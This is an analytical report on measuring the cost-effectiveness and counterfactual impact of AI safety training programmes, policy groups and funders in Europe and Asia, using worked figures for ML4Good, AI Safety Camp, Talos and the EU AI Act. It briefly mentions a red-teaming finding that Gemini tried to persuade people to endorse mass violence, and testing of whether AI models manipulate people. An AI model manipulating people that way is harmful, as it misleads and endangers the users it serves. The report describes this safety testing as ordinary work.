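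### When alumni become regulators

Both Talos and ML4Good list the European Commission among their alumni's employers. The Commission says its AI Office can evaluate general-purpose AI models, demand information and changes from the companies that provide them, and impose sanctions. An official there might do far more for AI safety than a nonprofit does through meetings.

Some of the officials share the nonprofits' concerns. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that many people in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophes. Bertuzzi writes that the movement's agenda is gaining influence in the office over a rival one centred on human rights, and that this could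 affect how the EU regulates AI companies.

"Many" in the report could mean ten or thirty people in a unit of just over 40, and a link could be a fellowship, a former job or a circle of friends. The report therefore doesn't show how many staff were programme alumni, or whether a programme got any of them hired. *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (February 2024) told readers of an effective altruism forum that the office wanted about 80 people from outside the Commission's digital department, and urged them to encourage talented friends to apply. Someone who read that post could have applied without taking a course.

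The second condition looks more favourable here than it does for junior researchers. Transformer reported that low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all the member states had made it hard for the office to hire. The job of leading the safety unit stayed vacant for about a year and a half. A graduate who accepted a post there may have filled one that would otherwise have stayed empty. But if posts are empty because of pay and procedures, training more candidates won't fill them.

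Once hired, an official still has to change a decision to have an impact, and junior staff need their superiors' agreement to do that. In December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported the appointment of the safety unit's first head, Matthieu Delescluse, who already had two decades of experience in digital policy. The AI Act also requires the office to deal with systemic risks, so a colleague with no interest in effective altruism would have to work on many of the same problems.

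An evaluator should look for decisions where the unit had a real choice, such as whether to test a model first for help with cyberattacks or for discrimination. If alumni wanted to run the cyberattack test first, their colleagues disagreed, and the unit followed the alumni, that would be evidence of influence. A test that everyone recommended would have gone ahead without the alumni.

The influence could also do harm. People who put human rights first may see a shift towards catastrophic risks as a loss, and companies could use officials' personal ties to attack the office's decisions. Talos, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, says it already faces a related problem because some European institutions can't or won't take staff funded by a single American donor.

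Talos has a more direct claim to influence through the Code of Practice. According to its 2024 appeal, one of its alumni co-chaired a working group. The questions about Daniel Privitera's seat apply here, and an evaluator would also need to know whether the graduate would have been a candidate without Talos.

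## Cost per attributable outcome

Once an evaluator has estimated how many careers or clauses depended on an organization, a funder will want to know what each one cost. The cost per attributable outcome is the organization's full spending divided by the outcomes that would not have occurred without it:

cost per attributable outcome = full cost ÷ (outcomes × share that depended on the organization)

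Cost per output is easier to calculate than cost per attributable outcome, and usually much lower. Carolina Oliveira told Gaspar that an ML4Good course costs about €30,000 for some 20 people. That is about €1,500 per participant. If three of the 20 owe their AI safety careers to the course, as in the earlier example, each of those careers cost about €10,000. The cost per participant would be the same even if nobody's career depended on the course.

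### What to include in the cost

Overheads are the easiest cost to miss. Oliveira said the largest expense of a course was the teachers, assistants and cook, followed by the venue. ML4Good also had two full-time staff and planned 12 courses that year. If the €30,000 excludes these two staff and each costs €60,000 a year, the cost rises to €40,000 per course, or about €13,300 for each of the three careers.

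Unpaid work is harder to see because it isn't in the accounts. AI Safety Camp is a programme where small teams work on research projects, mostly online. Its organizers worked unpaid on the ninth edition, which had 150 participants. For a full version of the tenth, the camp budgeted $313,000, including $126,000 to pay three organizers for six months. If the organizers had worked unpaid again, the budget would have been 40% lower for the same amount of work.

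Mentors and hosts also give their time. MATS, whose mentors are volunteers, considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. A think tank has to supervise any Talos fellow it hosts. If a supervisor who costs €100,000 a year spends a tenth of their time on the fellow for six months, that adds €5,000 to the €20,000 Talos asks donors to give for the post.

The last item is the value of what staff could have done elsewhere. Suppose a course leader earns €50,000 but would otherwise have done research for which a funder would have been willing to pay €90,000. Her time on the course then costs €90,000, which replaces her salary in the total rather than adding to it.

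Even with complete accounts, evaluators can calculate different costs per outcome for the same programme. *Cost Effectiveness Webinar Presentation* (2026), from the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), describes how IPA helped the charity Village Enterprise settle its method. They had to decide how to convert currencies, adjust for inflation and discount later benefits, which outcome to count and in what unit, and how long the effects would last. If two AI safety programmes made these choices differently, evaluators could not compare their costs.

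### The 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp

Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) audited 17 training programmes and found that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Someone from MATS suggested in reply that the camp did so because its fundraising was going badly, and that richer programmes had little reason to.

The camp hired a consultancy, Arb Research, which published its assessment in 2024. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the assessment presents one of them, Gavin Leech, as typical of the researchers the camp had produced.

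Arb used a survey of participants from every camp, which 24 people, or about 10%, answered. It also looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all held online, and compared what they had published before and after the camp.

Twenty-one of the 101 attendees first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after attending.

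In the survey, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal (the assessment later mentions five), and another eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. If the camp changed no careers among those who didn't reply, the rate is four out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure. It estimated with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

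Arb used the organizers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year as the costs and assumed 100 participants. It calculated results for rates of 5% and 10%. The 1.6% column below uses the same method with Arb's most cautious rate.

| Yearly budget | Cost per researcher at 1.6% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $37,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $187,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

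Arb's main estimate, $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher, spans the middle two of its four results. It pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate, which makes sense if extra money produces more researchers, but Arb gives no evidence that it does. AI Safety Camp quoted the range as a preliminary result in an appeal for donations. At the same rates, the full $313,000 version of the tenth camp, with 125 team members, would have cost $25,000 to $50,000 per researcher, but the camp raised only enough for a cheaper version.

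Arb couldn't find counterfactual estimates for similar programmes such as MATS, so it compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals. The fund's grants for people to train themselves in AI safety averaged $53,000 for a year. Even if every such grant had produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, the camp's cost per new researcher compared well.

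This comparison makes the camp look better than it should. A training grant supports someone for a year, while the camp budgeted only $1,000 for each team member and left them to support themselves. Some alumni may also need a training grant afterwards, in which case producing the new researcher costs $65,000 to $83,000 in total. Arb acknowledges that programmes at different career stages complement one another.

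Arb acknowledged other weaknesses. Some of the eight might have published without the camp. The samples were also small, and with eight people out of 101, chance alone leaves the true rate uncertain between roughly 4% and 15%. Arb did not judge the quality of anyone's research, and it assumed that more safety research is good and that the camp did no harm. Still, Sam Holton, who led the work, had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed and was surprised by how many clear cases there were.

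The estimate is now historical, because Arb tracked people who had attended the sixth edition of AI Safety Camp or earlier, and by early 2026 the camp was raising money for its twelfth.

### Counting research years

Arb counts each new researcher once, whether they stay for six months or thirty years. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses a finer unit, the quality-adjusted research year. This is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, starting now. The work has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI models with doctored inputs.

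Other work counts for more or less. An hour of a professor's time is worth ten of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time is worth a tenth of one. The calculation for each participant is:

research years = job weight × ability × total over 60 years of (time worked × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI)

The programme's benefit is this total with the programme minus the total without it, added up over all participants.

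In the Center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers and gives each a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That averages 0.6 research years per researcher, or 60 in total, at about $1,700 per research year.

That example leaves out the time discount. In its full model, the Center treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, because early researchers can shape a field that is growing fast. At that rate, 60 years of work are worth about as much as 4.5 years at today's value, and the price in the example rises to about $22,000.

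People who think the most useful research will need more advanced AI models would reject this discount. The discount matters most for courses aimed at students. An undergraduate might take eight years to finish a PhD, and at the Center's rate, six research years then are worth one today. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, 0.23 research years then would be worth one today.

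The table shows some of the results, and its last column divides the cost by the research years. The results for the student group and for Atlas, a fellowship for school pupils, come from a companion piece by the Center for AI Safety.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a conference | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
| Workshop at a conference | $110,000 | 360 | $300 |
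| Competition to find hidden flaws in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| One talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |
| Atlas | $9 million | 43 | $209,000 |

The Center estimates that the social event was about 170 times as cost-effective as hiring a scientist, mainly because it cost $15 per person and many of the guests were professors. It doesn't conclude that it should hold only social events, because a second or third would attract fewer new people. The Center was also assessing its own events, and most of its inputs were guesses. Results can differ more than a thousandfold between two reasonable views about which research is relevant.

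The cost per research year implied by Arb's estimate depends heavily on these weights. Suppose AI Safety Camp recruits an average scientist for $30,000, and she does relevant work for the next ten years. With the 20% discount, that work is worth four research years, at $7,500 each. If she needs three years of training first, the cost nearly doubles to about $14,600. If her subject is also ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, it falls to about $1,500.

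The unit is of little use for judging policy groups. The Center points out that the unit gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a Brussels nonprofit that improved a law would score zero unless it also changed what researchers do.

### What a Talos placement costs

For training programmes in policy, an evaluator can count careers instead. Talos Network projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year. The cost rises as the definition of success becomes stricter:

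- €2.5 million ÷ 50 fellows = €50,000 per fellow
- €50,000 ÷ 70% placed = about €71,000 per placement
- €71,000 ÷ 20% attributable = about €357,000 per attributable placement

The 20% is an assumption. It would be right if, for example, 40% of the placed fellows would not have got their jobs without Talos, and half of those fellows' employers would have found nobody as good. At 50%, the cost would be €143,000, and at 5%, €1.4 million.

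The budget also pays for other things, including an alumni network, placement posts and a new programme for people with at least ten years' experience, so charging all of it to the fellowship overstates the cost of each placement. But the 70% rate comes from earlier fellows and may not hold for later ones. A rate of 55% would raise the final figure to about €455,000.

Talos tells donors that €20,000 pays for a six-month junior placement. This is the marginal cost, which excludes the staff and the course because they are already in place. It is the right starting point for a donor considering the €200,000 that Talos was seeking, which would fund ten placements. A funder deciding whether to keep the whole programme running needs the average cost, which is higher because it includes the staff and the course. Dividing either figure by the share of placements that change a career gives the cost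 per career changed.

The share of outcomes attributable to a program depends on which outcome is counted. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where* reports that participants in TARA, a part-time course in Australia, gave themselves an average 41.8% chance of finishing the same curriculum alone. If they are right, about 58% of completions depended on TARA. The share of their later careers that depended on TARA could be far smaller.

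An unusual unit can make a programme look cheap. Future Academy, a career programme that wasn't only about AI, spent $229,726 including salaries, or $11,000 per fellow. It reported a cost of about $10,000 per "counterfactual" career contribution. These contributions are points on a scale rather than whole careers, and a single fellow can earn several, which is why the cost per contribution is lower than the cost per fellow.

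### Are groups outside the hubs cheaper?

One argument for funding groups outside the main hubs is that their staff earn less. Good salary figures for the same AI safety job in different cities are hard to find. FAR.AI's *Finance Analyst*, an advertisement from a research nonprofit in Berkeley, lists a salary of $100,000 to $130,000 a year. *Career compensation*, a personal guide to engineers' pay in the AI industry, gives rough ratios between cities. The table applies those ratios to the middle of the Berkeley range, so it estimates the pay gap rather than reporting real salaries.

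| City | Pay compared with top American cities | Equivalent of a $115,000 job in Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| London | 50–65% | $58,000–75,000 |
| Paris | 40–55% | $46,000–63,000 |
| Singapore or Tokyo | 50–70% | $58,000–81,000 |

For Brussels, the nearest evidence is what Talos asks donors to pay for its placement posts, which works out at €40,000 a year for a junior post and €50,000 for a senior one. The pay gap with America is smaller for the people in most demand. According to the guide, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pay senior engineers in London almost as much as in America, and a safety group in London has to compete with them.

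A gap in salaries also overstates the gap in total costs. Suppose a group in Berkeley spends $1 million a year, 70% of it on salaries, and a similar group in Paris pays its staff half as much. If travel, software and other costs are the same, the Paris group spends $650,000. It gives better value only if:

rise in the chance of success in Paris ÷ rise in Berkeley > cost in Paris ÷ cost in Berkeley

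The Paris group costs 65% as much as the Berkeley group. If the Berkeley group raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, the Paris group has to raise the chance of an equally good one by more than 6.5 points to have more impact per dollar. Lower pay therefore means more impact per dollar only if staff quality, access and the chance of success are close enough to those in the hub.

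Staff quality may differ because, as Siddhi Pal observed, sought-after European experts often leave for better-paid jobs in America. But many good people stay for family or other reasons, or can't get a visa. A funder who can read a group's papers and talk to its staff will learn little more from knowing its city. Experience may be a bigger problem than talent. Oliveira said that two experienced teaching assistants can manage an ML4Good course, but two new ones would struggle with 20 people. Where experienced instructors are scarce, organizers may need to hire more instructors or fly in experienced ones, which uses up some of the savings.

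Which location gives better access depends on the work. A Brussels group can meet a Commission official at short notice and learn which clause is at risk, while a Berkeley group would have to fly in or hire someone local, so the Brussels group would be worth funding even if it cost more. For research that relies on daily contact with the staff of AI companies, a group near San Francisco has the advantage. Comparing salaries makes most sense for work that people could do equally well in either place, such as writing software or teaching an online course.

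The chance that a course changes someone's career can be higher or lower outside a hub. For ML4Good's course in Singapore, jobs are probably scarcer, which lowers the chance, but rival courses are probably scarcer too, which raises it. Suppose a course in a hub costs $15,000 per person and causes one in 20 participants to change career, which comes to $300,000 per career change. A course elsewhere that costs $5,000 per person would match that if it caused one in 60 to change career.

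Small organizations also spread their fixed costs over fewer people. Oliveira thinks each ML4Good course probably cost more when the team organized them one at a time. The charity evaluator GiveWell found in *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026) that a programme in Nigeria was about twice as cost-effective as expected. The programme had grown, which spread the cost of its central office over more people, and had found cheaper ways to work.

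The third reason was that Nigeria's currency had lost value, so dollars from American donors paid for more. A dollar grant to a Tokyo group likewise buys more work when the yen falls, even though the group is no better at its job. Funders should use actual exchange rates to work out what they paid. The alternative, purchasing power parity, adjusts for local prices and is better for comparing living standards than for comparing grants.

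### Dividing by one uncertain success

A training programme has dozens of graduates, but a policy group may have one possible success in five years. Suppose a group in Brussels spends €1 million a year and has a 10% chance each year of securing a rule that would not otherwise exist. On average, such a rule costs €10 million. An evaluator who looks back after five years, and somehow knows exactly which rules depended on the group, would find one of these results:

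| Attributable rules in five years | Probability | Apparent cost per rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | No figure, because one can't divide by zero |
| One | 33% | €5 million |
| Two or more | 8% | €2.5 million or less |

None of the possible results is close to the true cost per outcome of €10 million. The group will probably appear to have achieved nothing, and if it doesn't, it will look at least twice as cost-effective as it is. Groups with a success to report are also more likely to publish a cost per outcome, so published figures will tend to be too low.

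In practice the evaluator doesn't know whether a rule depended on the group, which makes the ratio even less stable. If the group spent €5 million and the EU adopted one rule it had asked for, a 50% chance that the rule depended on the group gives a cost of €10 million per attributable rule. A 14% chance, the figure in the earlier testing-clause example, gives about €36 million, and a 2% chance gives €250 million. An evaluator relying on a few meetings and one friendly official could easily believe any of these percentages.

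Averaging such ratios across evaluators distorts them further by inflating the cost. Suppose two evaluators assess a €1 million grant to a group seeking a new rule. One estimates that the group raises the chance of adoption by 1 percentage point and the other by 19, an average of 10. Their costs per rule are €100 million and about €5 million, which average about €53 million, whereas a 10-point effect implies a cost of €10 million. The lower estimate of the effect dominates the average cost because dividing the grant by a very small effect gives a very large cost.

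Dividing outcomes by cost, instead of cost by outcomes, avoids this problem. The two evaluators expect 0.01 and 0.19 rules per million euros, which correctly average to 0.1. A group with no success gets a zero instead of no figure, and one that made a good rule less likely gets a meaningful negative number. The Center for AI Safety reports research years per million dollars, which has the same advantage.

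Funders can also evaluate many grants together. Twenty groups like the one in Brussels would spend €100 million over five years and win about ten rules between them. If their successes were independent, the total would almost always be between 4 and 16, for an apparent cost of €6 million to €25 million per rule. That range is precise enough to help funders decide whether to keep funding policy work in Brussels, but not which of the twenty groups to drop.

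## How funders have judged grantees in Europe and Asia

A funder deciding which of those twenty groups to drop has to judge each one separately. It can estimate what a grant might achieve before making it, and find out afterwards what it did achieve. Suppose a foundation gives €200,000 to a group in Warsaw that it thinks has a 10% chance of getting a testing requirement into Polish law. That may be a good choice even though the group will probably fail. If the requirement passes, the foundation still has to find out whether the group contributed, and it can't learn that from its reasons for making the grant.

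Most of what funders have published about grantees in Europe and Asia explains why they chose them.

### How funders choose

Coefficient Giving has come closest to using a common measure. In 2026 it invited proposals from organizations that help people move into careers with a large social benefit. It received 474 applications and awarded about $13 million to 28 organizations, according to its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). The most common grants went to fellowships and to career advice programmes linked to effective altruism, in Sweden, France, Israel, Norway, Estonia and Poland. Coefficient Giving judged these by how many career transitions they could bring about per unit of budget.

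The 28 grants cover more than AI safety. Thirteen support careers in any of the funder's priority areas, and the others concentrate on one or two causes, most often global health.

Transitions per unit of budget is the inverse of cost per placement, so it has the same weakness. A programme in Oslo that expects 20 transitions, 15 of which would have happened anyway, would get a score four times as high as it should. The review doesn't say whether Coefficient Giving excluded such transitions.

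Coefficient Giving expects each dollar to create about $5,500 of social benefit, but calls this estimate early and uncertain. In another forecast, it gave a 25% chance of getting more than 40 applications. It got nearly twelve times that many, and concluded that it had underestimated both the size and the quality of the field.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, explains its grants in words. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) covers five grants, including $200,000 for Apart Research and $301,600 for Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin. Apart was running a six-month project for the EU's AI Office to test whether AI models manipulate people. Founders Pledge argued that the Office was about to gain enforcement powers and couldn't do enough of this testing itself. Future Matters runs groups in which about 130 organizations share information and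 plan joint responses to events such as the release of a powerful model. It took over two of these groups from organizations that could no longer run them, which suggests that people wanted the groups to continue.

In both cases Founders Pledge saw a gap that nobody else was likely to fill in time. An evaluator could later check whether the AI Office used Apart's measurements, and whether it would have had similar ones without Apart. The case for Apart and Future Matters includes no result comparable to the one Founders Pledge cited for a third grantee, FAR.AI in Berkeley. FAR.AI had shown that Google's Gemini would try to persuade people to endorse mass violence, and Google then cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

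Some funders publish much less. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a $129,000 grant for the Talos Fellowship and describes the fellowship's aims in two sentences, but includes nothing about what earlier fellows went on to do.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes detailed figures but not the reasons for them. In 2025, twelve evaluators, called recommenders, worked in three tracks. Each recommender specified how useful each additional dollar would be to each application, then revised those values after talking to the others. Jaan Tallinn used a similar method to specify how far to defer to each recommender. Software combined these inputs into grants, which Tallinn could still adjust.

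Much can depend on a few recommenders. The six on the main track gave nothing to SaferAI or The Future Society. Almost all of SaferAI's grant and all of The Future Society's came from the three people on the "freedom" track. The Simon Institute's whole grant came from the main track. The Singapore AI Safety Hub got $192,000 from the main track, $29,000 from the "fairness" track and the rest from an average of all the recommenders.

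Recommenders in one track may give zero to a group they like, because they have limited money and prefer other groups, or because they expect another track to fund it.

Funders also have little time. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked far more than the required hours on the freedom track and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. He thinks heavy reliance on rules of thumb is inevitable. His list of recommended nonprofits omits groups he considers a poor use of more money as well as groups he didn't have time to assess, so readers can't tell which ones he rejected.

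### What funders check afterwards

Before recommending a grant, Longview Philanthropy's staff ask what would happen without the money and make concrete predictions about the grant's effects, according to its *Grantmaking*. At later check-ins, they ask how the grant has done compared with their expectations and whether they would make it again.

In practice, Longview has been less consistent. Townsend (2023) assessed Longview's public fund in *Evaluation report* on behalf of Giving What We Can, an organization that encourages people to donate. He found that predictions were optional and that Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. He compared Longview's predictions for one older grant with public information and found that the grantee had met or exceeded them.

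Checking only renewed grants can make a funder's judgement look better than it is. Suppose a funder makes ten grants, of which five succeed, and renews four of the successes and one of the failures. If it checks only the five renewed grants, it will find a success rate of 80%, when the rate for all ten is 50%.

Townsend acknowledges limits to his evaluation. He and a colleague spent about ten working days on each funder, including planning, and saw the full reasoning for only some of Longview's grants. His own organization, Giving What We Can, had also started the fund, chosen Longview to run it and written its public reports. Longview's internal reasoning discussed a grant's possible downsides in almost every case Townsend could check. The public reports left these out, and he accepts that Giving What We Can was largely responsible. A funder's public reports can therefore make a grantee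 look better than the funder's staff think it is.

Longview's largest public grants to European groups concerned the EU's Code of Practice. In 2024 its fund gave $733,000, more than half of that year's total, to six civil society organizations that the EU had invited to help draft the Code. Longview argued that their expertise was valuable, that they needed varied funding to be credibly independent, and that they needed the money quickly. These are good reasons for choosing the grants, but they don't show what the six organizations changed. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare each group's dated proposals with the drafts of the Code.

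Longview publishes updates on earlier grants. In its one-line summaries for 2023, it reported that FAR.AI "found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI" and that another grantee "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". Anyone can look up FAR.AI's research result, but the claim about the convention is much harder to check because it depends on what governments would have done without the grantee.

Longview Philanthropy is closing its public *Emerging Challenges Fund* and promises a final grant report before the end of 2026. Longview also runs a private fund for AI grants and offers that fund's spending report to people who may donate more than $100,000, according to its *Frontier AI Fund*. Small donors and competing applicants don't get this offer.

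According to EA Funds, which ran it, the Long-Term Future Fund specialized in small, speculative grants and made more than 820 from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million in total. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021), one of the few outsiders to look back at the fund's results, briefly searched the web for each of 23 grantees.

| Result | Grants | Share of the money |
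|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As expected | 5 | 18% |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information | 6 | 36% |

The share of grants that met expectations was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on how the six with too little information to judge turned out. Sempere at first assumed such projects had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

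One of the two cases Sempere describes in detail is a $50,000 grant for Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. The website was in Russian, which Sempere couldn't read, so he relied on what the grantee, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told him. Matyuhin said the grant had kept Kocherga open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected. If Matyuhin was right, the grant helped Kocherga survive, but the account includes little about what visitors did differently because Kocherga existed, which a Russian speaker could have asked them.

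Sempere kept his other verdicts private. Many grantees had taken reasonable risks, and he thought a public failure or a mistaken verdict could hurt them. Some grantees themselves asked for privacy. The fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and 52 grantees asked it not to publish reports about theirs, according to its payout report.

A manager of the fund has said it commissioned some evaluation of past grants but was unhappy with the results. The managers decided to close the fund in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, so a new team shouldn't inherit its name. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and promised regular public reports with an assessment of impact, the first before the end of 2026.

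Less information is available on grantees in Asia. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures for Singapore show how much its recommenders thought the hub deserved, and Longview lists $50,000 for talks between American and Chinese experts. Founders Pledge writes that its grants restarted important conversations between the United States, China and Russia, but this is its own account of its success. None of these sources evaluates an organization based in Asia, and it is unclear whether any funder has published such an evaluation.

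### Evaluations that stay private

Funders may know more than they publish. After the audit of 17 training programmes appeared, someone from MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several highly detailed studies of MATS's impact but never published them. The same person expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. This is weak evidence that Coefficient Giving has studied Talos or any other group outside the hubs in such depth, because MATS is in Berkeley and the remark about other grantees was a guess.

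People who want the studies published argue that other donors could use them, that programmes could learn from one another, and that outsiders could find mistakes. Mistakes can spread because funders influence each other's decisions. For *Improving Impact Infrastructure in the Talent Space*, Wasteson Wallén and Gruban (2025) interviewed seven funders, most of whom had made or considered grants to organizations that help people into high-impact careers. Four said that the decisions of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) significantly influenced their own. If one of its private studies overrates a programme, several other funders may repeat the error without having read the study. A group may then have five funders, only one of which assessed it independently.

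One argument for secrecy is that publishing how a funder makes decisions could distort them, for example by teaching applicants what to write. The person from MATS also argued that Coefficient Giving employs most of the best evaluators in the field, and that outsiders would struggle to evaluate grantees because experts disagree even about whether some well-known safety techniques do more good than harm.

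Critics answered that understanding AI safety and measuring impact are different skills, and that a funder choosing among grants isn't trying to measure what each grant caused. The critics have the better case on careers. An evaluator doesn't need a theory of AI risk to find out whether a graduate of a Brussels fellowship would have got the same job without it. Expertise matters more for judging research, whose value is itself in dispute. Both sides liked the idea of an independent evaluator, and the person from MATS would have funded one but for the obvious conflict of interest.

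### The European AI & Society Fund's 2023 report

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations and gives it mainly to groups that defend digital rights and social justice. Few of these groups would call themselves AI safety organizations, but they worked on the same law. The fund has published an unusually full account of what they achieved.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) summarizes what 16 grantees wrote about themselves in April 2023. The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act that June. The report, published in October, lists twelve positions that grantees had argued for and the Parliament had adopted, and calls the results "tangible victories". It also notes that negotiations with the Council had begun by then. Those negotiations changed much of the Act's text.

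The table shows what became of seven of the twelve in the Act the EU adopted in 2024. The middle column gives the Commission's proposal, a rough guide to what the law would have contained if nobody had changed the proposal.

| Position that the fund counted | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live biometric identification in public places | Ban for police, with exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions |
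| Ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards, at work and in education | No ban | Ban at work and in education only |
| Ban on predictive policing | No ban | Ban only on predictions about individuals that rest solely on profiling or personality |
| Human rights assessments by organizations that use high-risk systems | None | Duty for public bodies and some companies |
| Migration forecasting tools count as high-risk | No | No |
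| Duties for general-purpose AI | None | Duties, but lighter than the Parliament wanted |
| Right to complain about an AI system | None | Right to complain to a national authority |

The groups got all seven of their positions in the Parliament's vote. The final Act kept only the right to complain largely intact. Four other positions survived in a narrower form, the rule on live biometric identification ended up close to where it had started, and migration forecasting was dropped. Counting each narrower version as half a point gives a preference attainment of 43%.

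Compared with the Commission's proposal, though, five of the seven provisions moved in the direction the groups wanted, which is a more substantial change in the law than the score suggests. The European AI & Society Fund has since given a more sober account in *How ready are social and tech justice organisations*. It still counts the bans as significant victories, but accepts that the Act falls short in many ways and lets companies judge how risky their own products are.

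European Digital Rights (EDRi), which helped coordinate the grantees' coalition, told the fund that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements". But many MEPs were already sympathetic. The Parliament had called for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces in October 2021, the year these grants began. Digital rights groups had been campaigning before that vote, so they may have helped bring it about too, but the new grants can hardly have caused it.

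The report also lists the inclusion of general-purpose AI among the changes the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had advocated. The Future of Life Institute had also advocated this, and the Council of the EU had agreed to include such systems before the Parliament voted. A donor who reads both advocacy groups' reports could easily count this provision twice.

A less prominent claim, about standards for the Act, is more convincing. When the Commission asked European standards bodies to write them, the Irish group pointed out technical errors in the request, and the Commission corrected them. According to the report, no other organization had raised these points. An evaluator can check this by comparing the group's dated letter with the two versions of the request. The correction may be worth less than a ban on emotion recognition at work, but the Irish group's counterfactual share of it is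 probably much larger.

The fund also reported setbacks, including that grantees failed to win a full ban on using harmful technologies against migrants and found the Council hard to reach. But the fund anonymized grantees' opinions of its own procedures, while naming them in the passages about their achievements. Grantees could therefore criticize the fund without risk, but had no such protection if they admitted that their own campaigns had changed nothing.

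### Why both sides prefer good news

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows more than the other. A group in Brussels may know that an official had made up her mind before its briefing, or that she used a rival's memo instead. A funder in California usually doesn't know this, and the group has a reason not to mention it because it wants its grant renewed.

The funder also gains when a grant succeeds. The success reflects well on the programme officer who recommended the grant, and many funders have donors of their own to satisfy. The European AI & Society Fund had 17 funding partners in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*. An earlier summary for its partners, written when it was called the European AI Fund, reports that grantees had achieved "tangible impact in changing legislation". That claim had passed from the grantees to the fund and then to the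 fund's donors, and nobody along the way had much reason to look for evidence against it.

The harm goes beyond a few inflated reports. Suppose one group in five has changed a rule. All of these groups report it, and half of the others falsely claim to have done the same. Only a third of the reported successes are then real. A funder who knows this will discount every claim by two-thirds, including those of an honest group. That group has to exaggerate too or lose money to groups that do.

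Self-reports have some value, and they don't all err in the same direction. The American lobbyists in the study described earlier often overrated their success, but those working for public interest groups tended to underrate theirs. The grantees of the European AI & Society Fund described the Parliament's position accurately, but their account stopped too early to be a reliable guide to the law. The fund could have corrected that a year later with a few days' work.

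Funders can also miss good work because they are far away from it. Mowshowitz advises donors to give where they have local knowledge, because others have usually already funded the opportunities that are easy to recognize. For example, a group in Jakarta that writes in Indonesian and persuades officials in private may do excellent work that no foreign funder can see.

### Checks that a small group can afford

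Local advisers are the cheapest remedy. Someone who knows the ministry in Jakarta can often tell within a day whether a claim is plausible. Three days of advice at €600 a day would cost €1,800, or 0.6% of a €300,000 grant. But independent advisers are hard to find in a city with only a few AI safety organizations, because anyone who knows the group well is likely to be a friend, a competitor or a former colleague. A retired official or a technology journalist would know less about AI safety but could be more neutral.

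An outside evaluation costs more. Ten working days, about what Townsend had for each funder, would cost €6,000 at the same rate. That is 2% of a €300,000 grant but 12% of a €50,000 one. A study with interviews and requests for official documents might take 60 days and cost €36,000, or 72% of the smaller grant.

Funders can reduce this cost by fully studying only a few grants, chosen at random. If a funder makes 40 grants of €50,000, full studies of four would cost €144,000, about 7% of the money granted. Every grantee would have a reason to keep good records, because any of them might be picked. The results would also give the funder an idea of how far to trust the other 36 grantees' reports.

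Funders could spread the cost of evaluation further by sharing an evaluator. Wasteson Wallén and Gruban estimate that donors spend more than $100 million a year on organizations that help people into high-impact careers. An evaluator costing $1 million a year would pay for itself if it made that spending just over 1% more effective. But funders might not use it. None of the seven funders Wasteson Wallén and Gruban interviewed treated data on past impact as the main criterion, and most put more weight on strategy, potential impact and the team. However, one had delayed a decision by nearly ten months because of uncertainty about an organization's impact, and three others said they would probably use such data if it were easy to get and other funders relied on it.

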